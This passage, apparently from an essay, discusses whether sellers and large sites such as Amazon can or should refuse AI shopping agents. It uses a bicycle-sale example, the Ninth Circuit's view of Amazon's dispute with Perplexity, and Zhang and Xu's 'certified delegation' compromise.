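A right to refuse may not be worth much to Omar if he loses the sale by using it. If he turns away Dana's agent, she can buy another bicycle, and he could lose the £40 he would have gained by selling at £240.

This matters more as agents become common. Suppose nine in ten buyers use an agent and three people are interested in Omar's bicycle. If each buyer's choice is independent, the chance that all three use agents is 0.9³, or about 73%. In that case, Omar can still refuse to deal with agents, but he would have no one left to sell to.

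The remedy is to let Omar refuse the software without refusing the buyer. An agent that gets the answer "people only" could pass the conversation to Dana by default. She can't be made to reply, but she stands to gain £40 at that price, a decent reward for two or three messages. If she still won't write, Omar loses a buyer who cared more about her time than about the bicycle, as sellers sometimes did before there were agents.

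Handing the conversation to Dana works less well if she relies on the agent because she can't easily write or speak. Omar's preference for a person would then be a much greater burden on her than a few lost minutes, and he may have to choose between accommodating her and losing the sale. A clear notice keeps him from being misled and still lets her take part.

### Who can afford to refuse?

Perplexity objects to strict rules on political grounds. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", meaning the right to have an assistant act for you. Requiring agents to get every site's consent would give the most power to the largest sites, which have good commercial reasons to refuse. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, though some customers might consider that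 an advantage.

The Ninth Circuit had some sympathy with this. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It also warned, in an opinion quoted by MediaPost, that the ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law could make customers criminals for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

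Leaving the matter to contracts doesn't remove the danger. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, fears there will be so many private terms that people risk legal trouble unless they check that they have permission to visit each service they use. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's clearly expressed wishes. He expects no easy answer, since site owners need some power to keep out attackers and will claim more than that.

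Zhang and Xu propose a compromise, using an economic model of a user, an agent's developer and a platform. If the platform can exclude any agent, users and developers invest too little in agents, because the platform can shut them out later. If users can send in any agent they like, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. The compromise, *certified delegation*, gives protected access to an agent that meets set standards, and the platform can't refuse it merely for being automated. The standards include clear authorisation from the user, records that others can audit, limits on how often the agent acts, and collecting no more data than it needs. The platform can still turn away an agent that fails them. This arrangement does better in their simulations, but they chose the numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from a real dispute.

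Certification could favour large firms, since Meta can afford an audit more easily than a small developer can. That is a reason to keep the requirements cheap to meet. Requiring an agent to say that it is software, stop when told to and not invent other sellers would cost developers almost nothing.

Omar and Amazon also don't need the same rights. Amazon sells to the general public, and when it shuts out agents, millions of customers lose a way to compare its offers with other sellers'. If Omar shuts out agents, Dana can still write to him herself.
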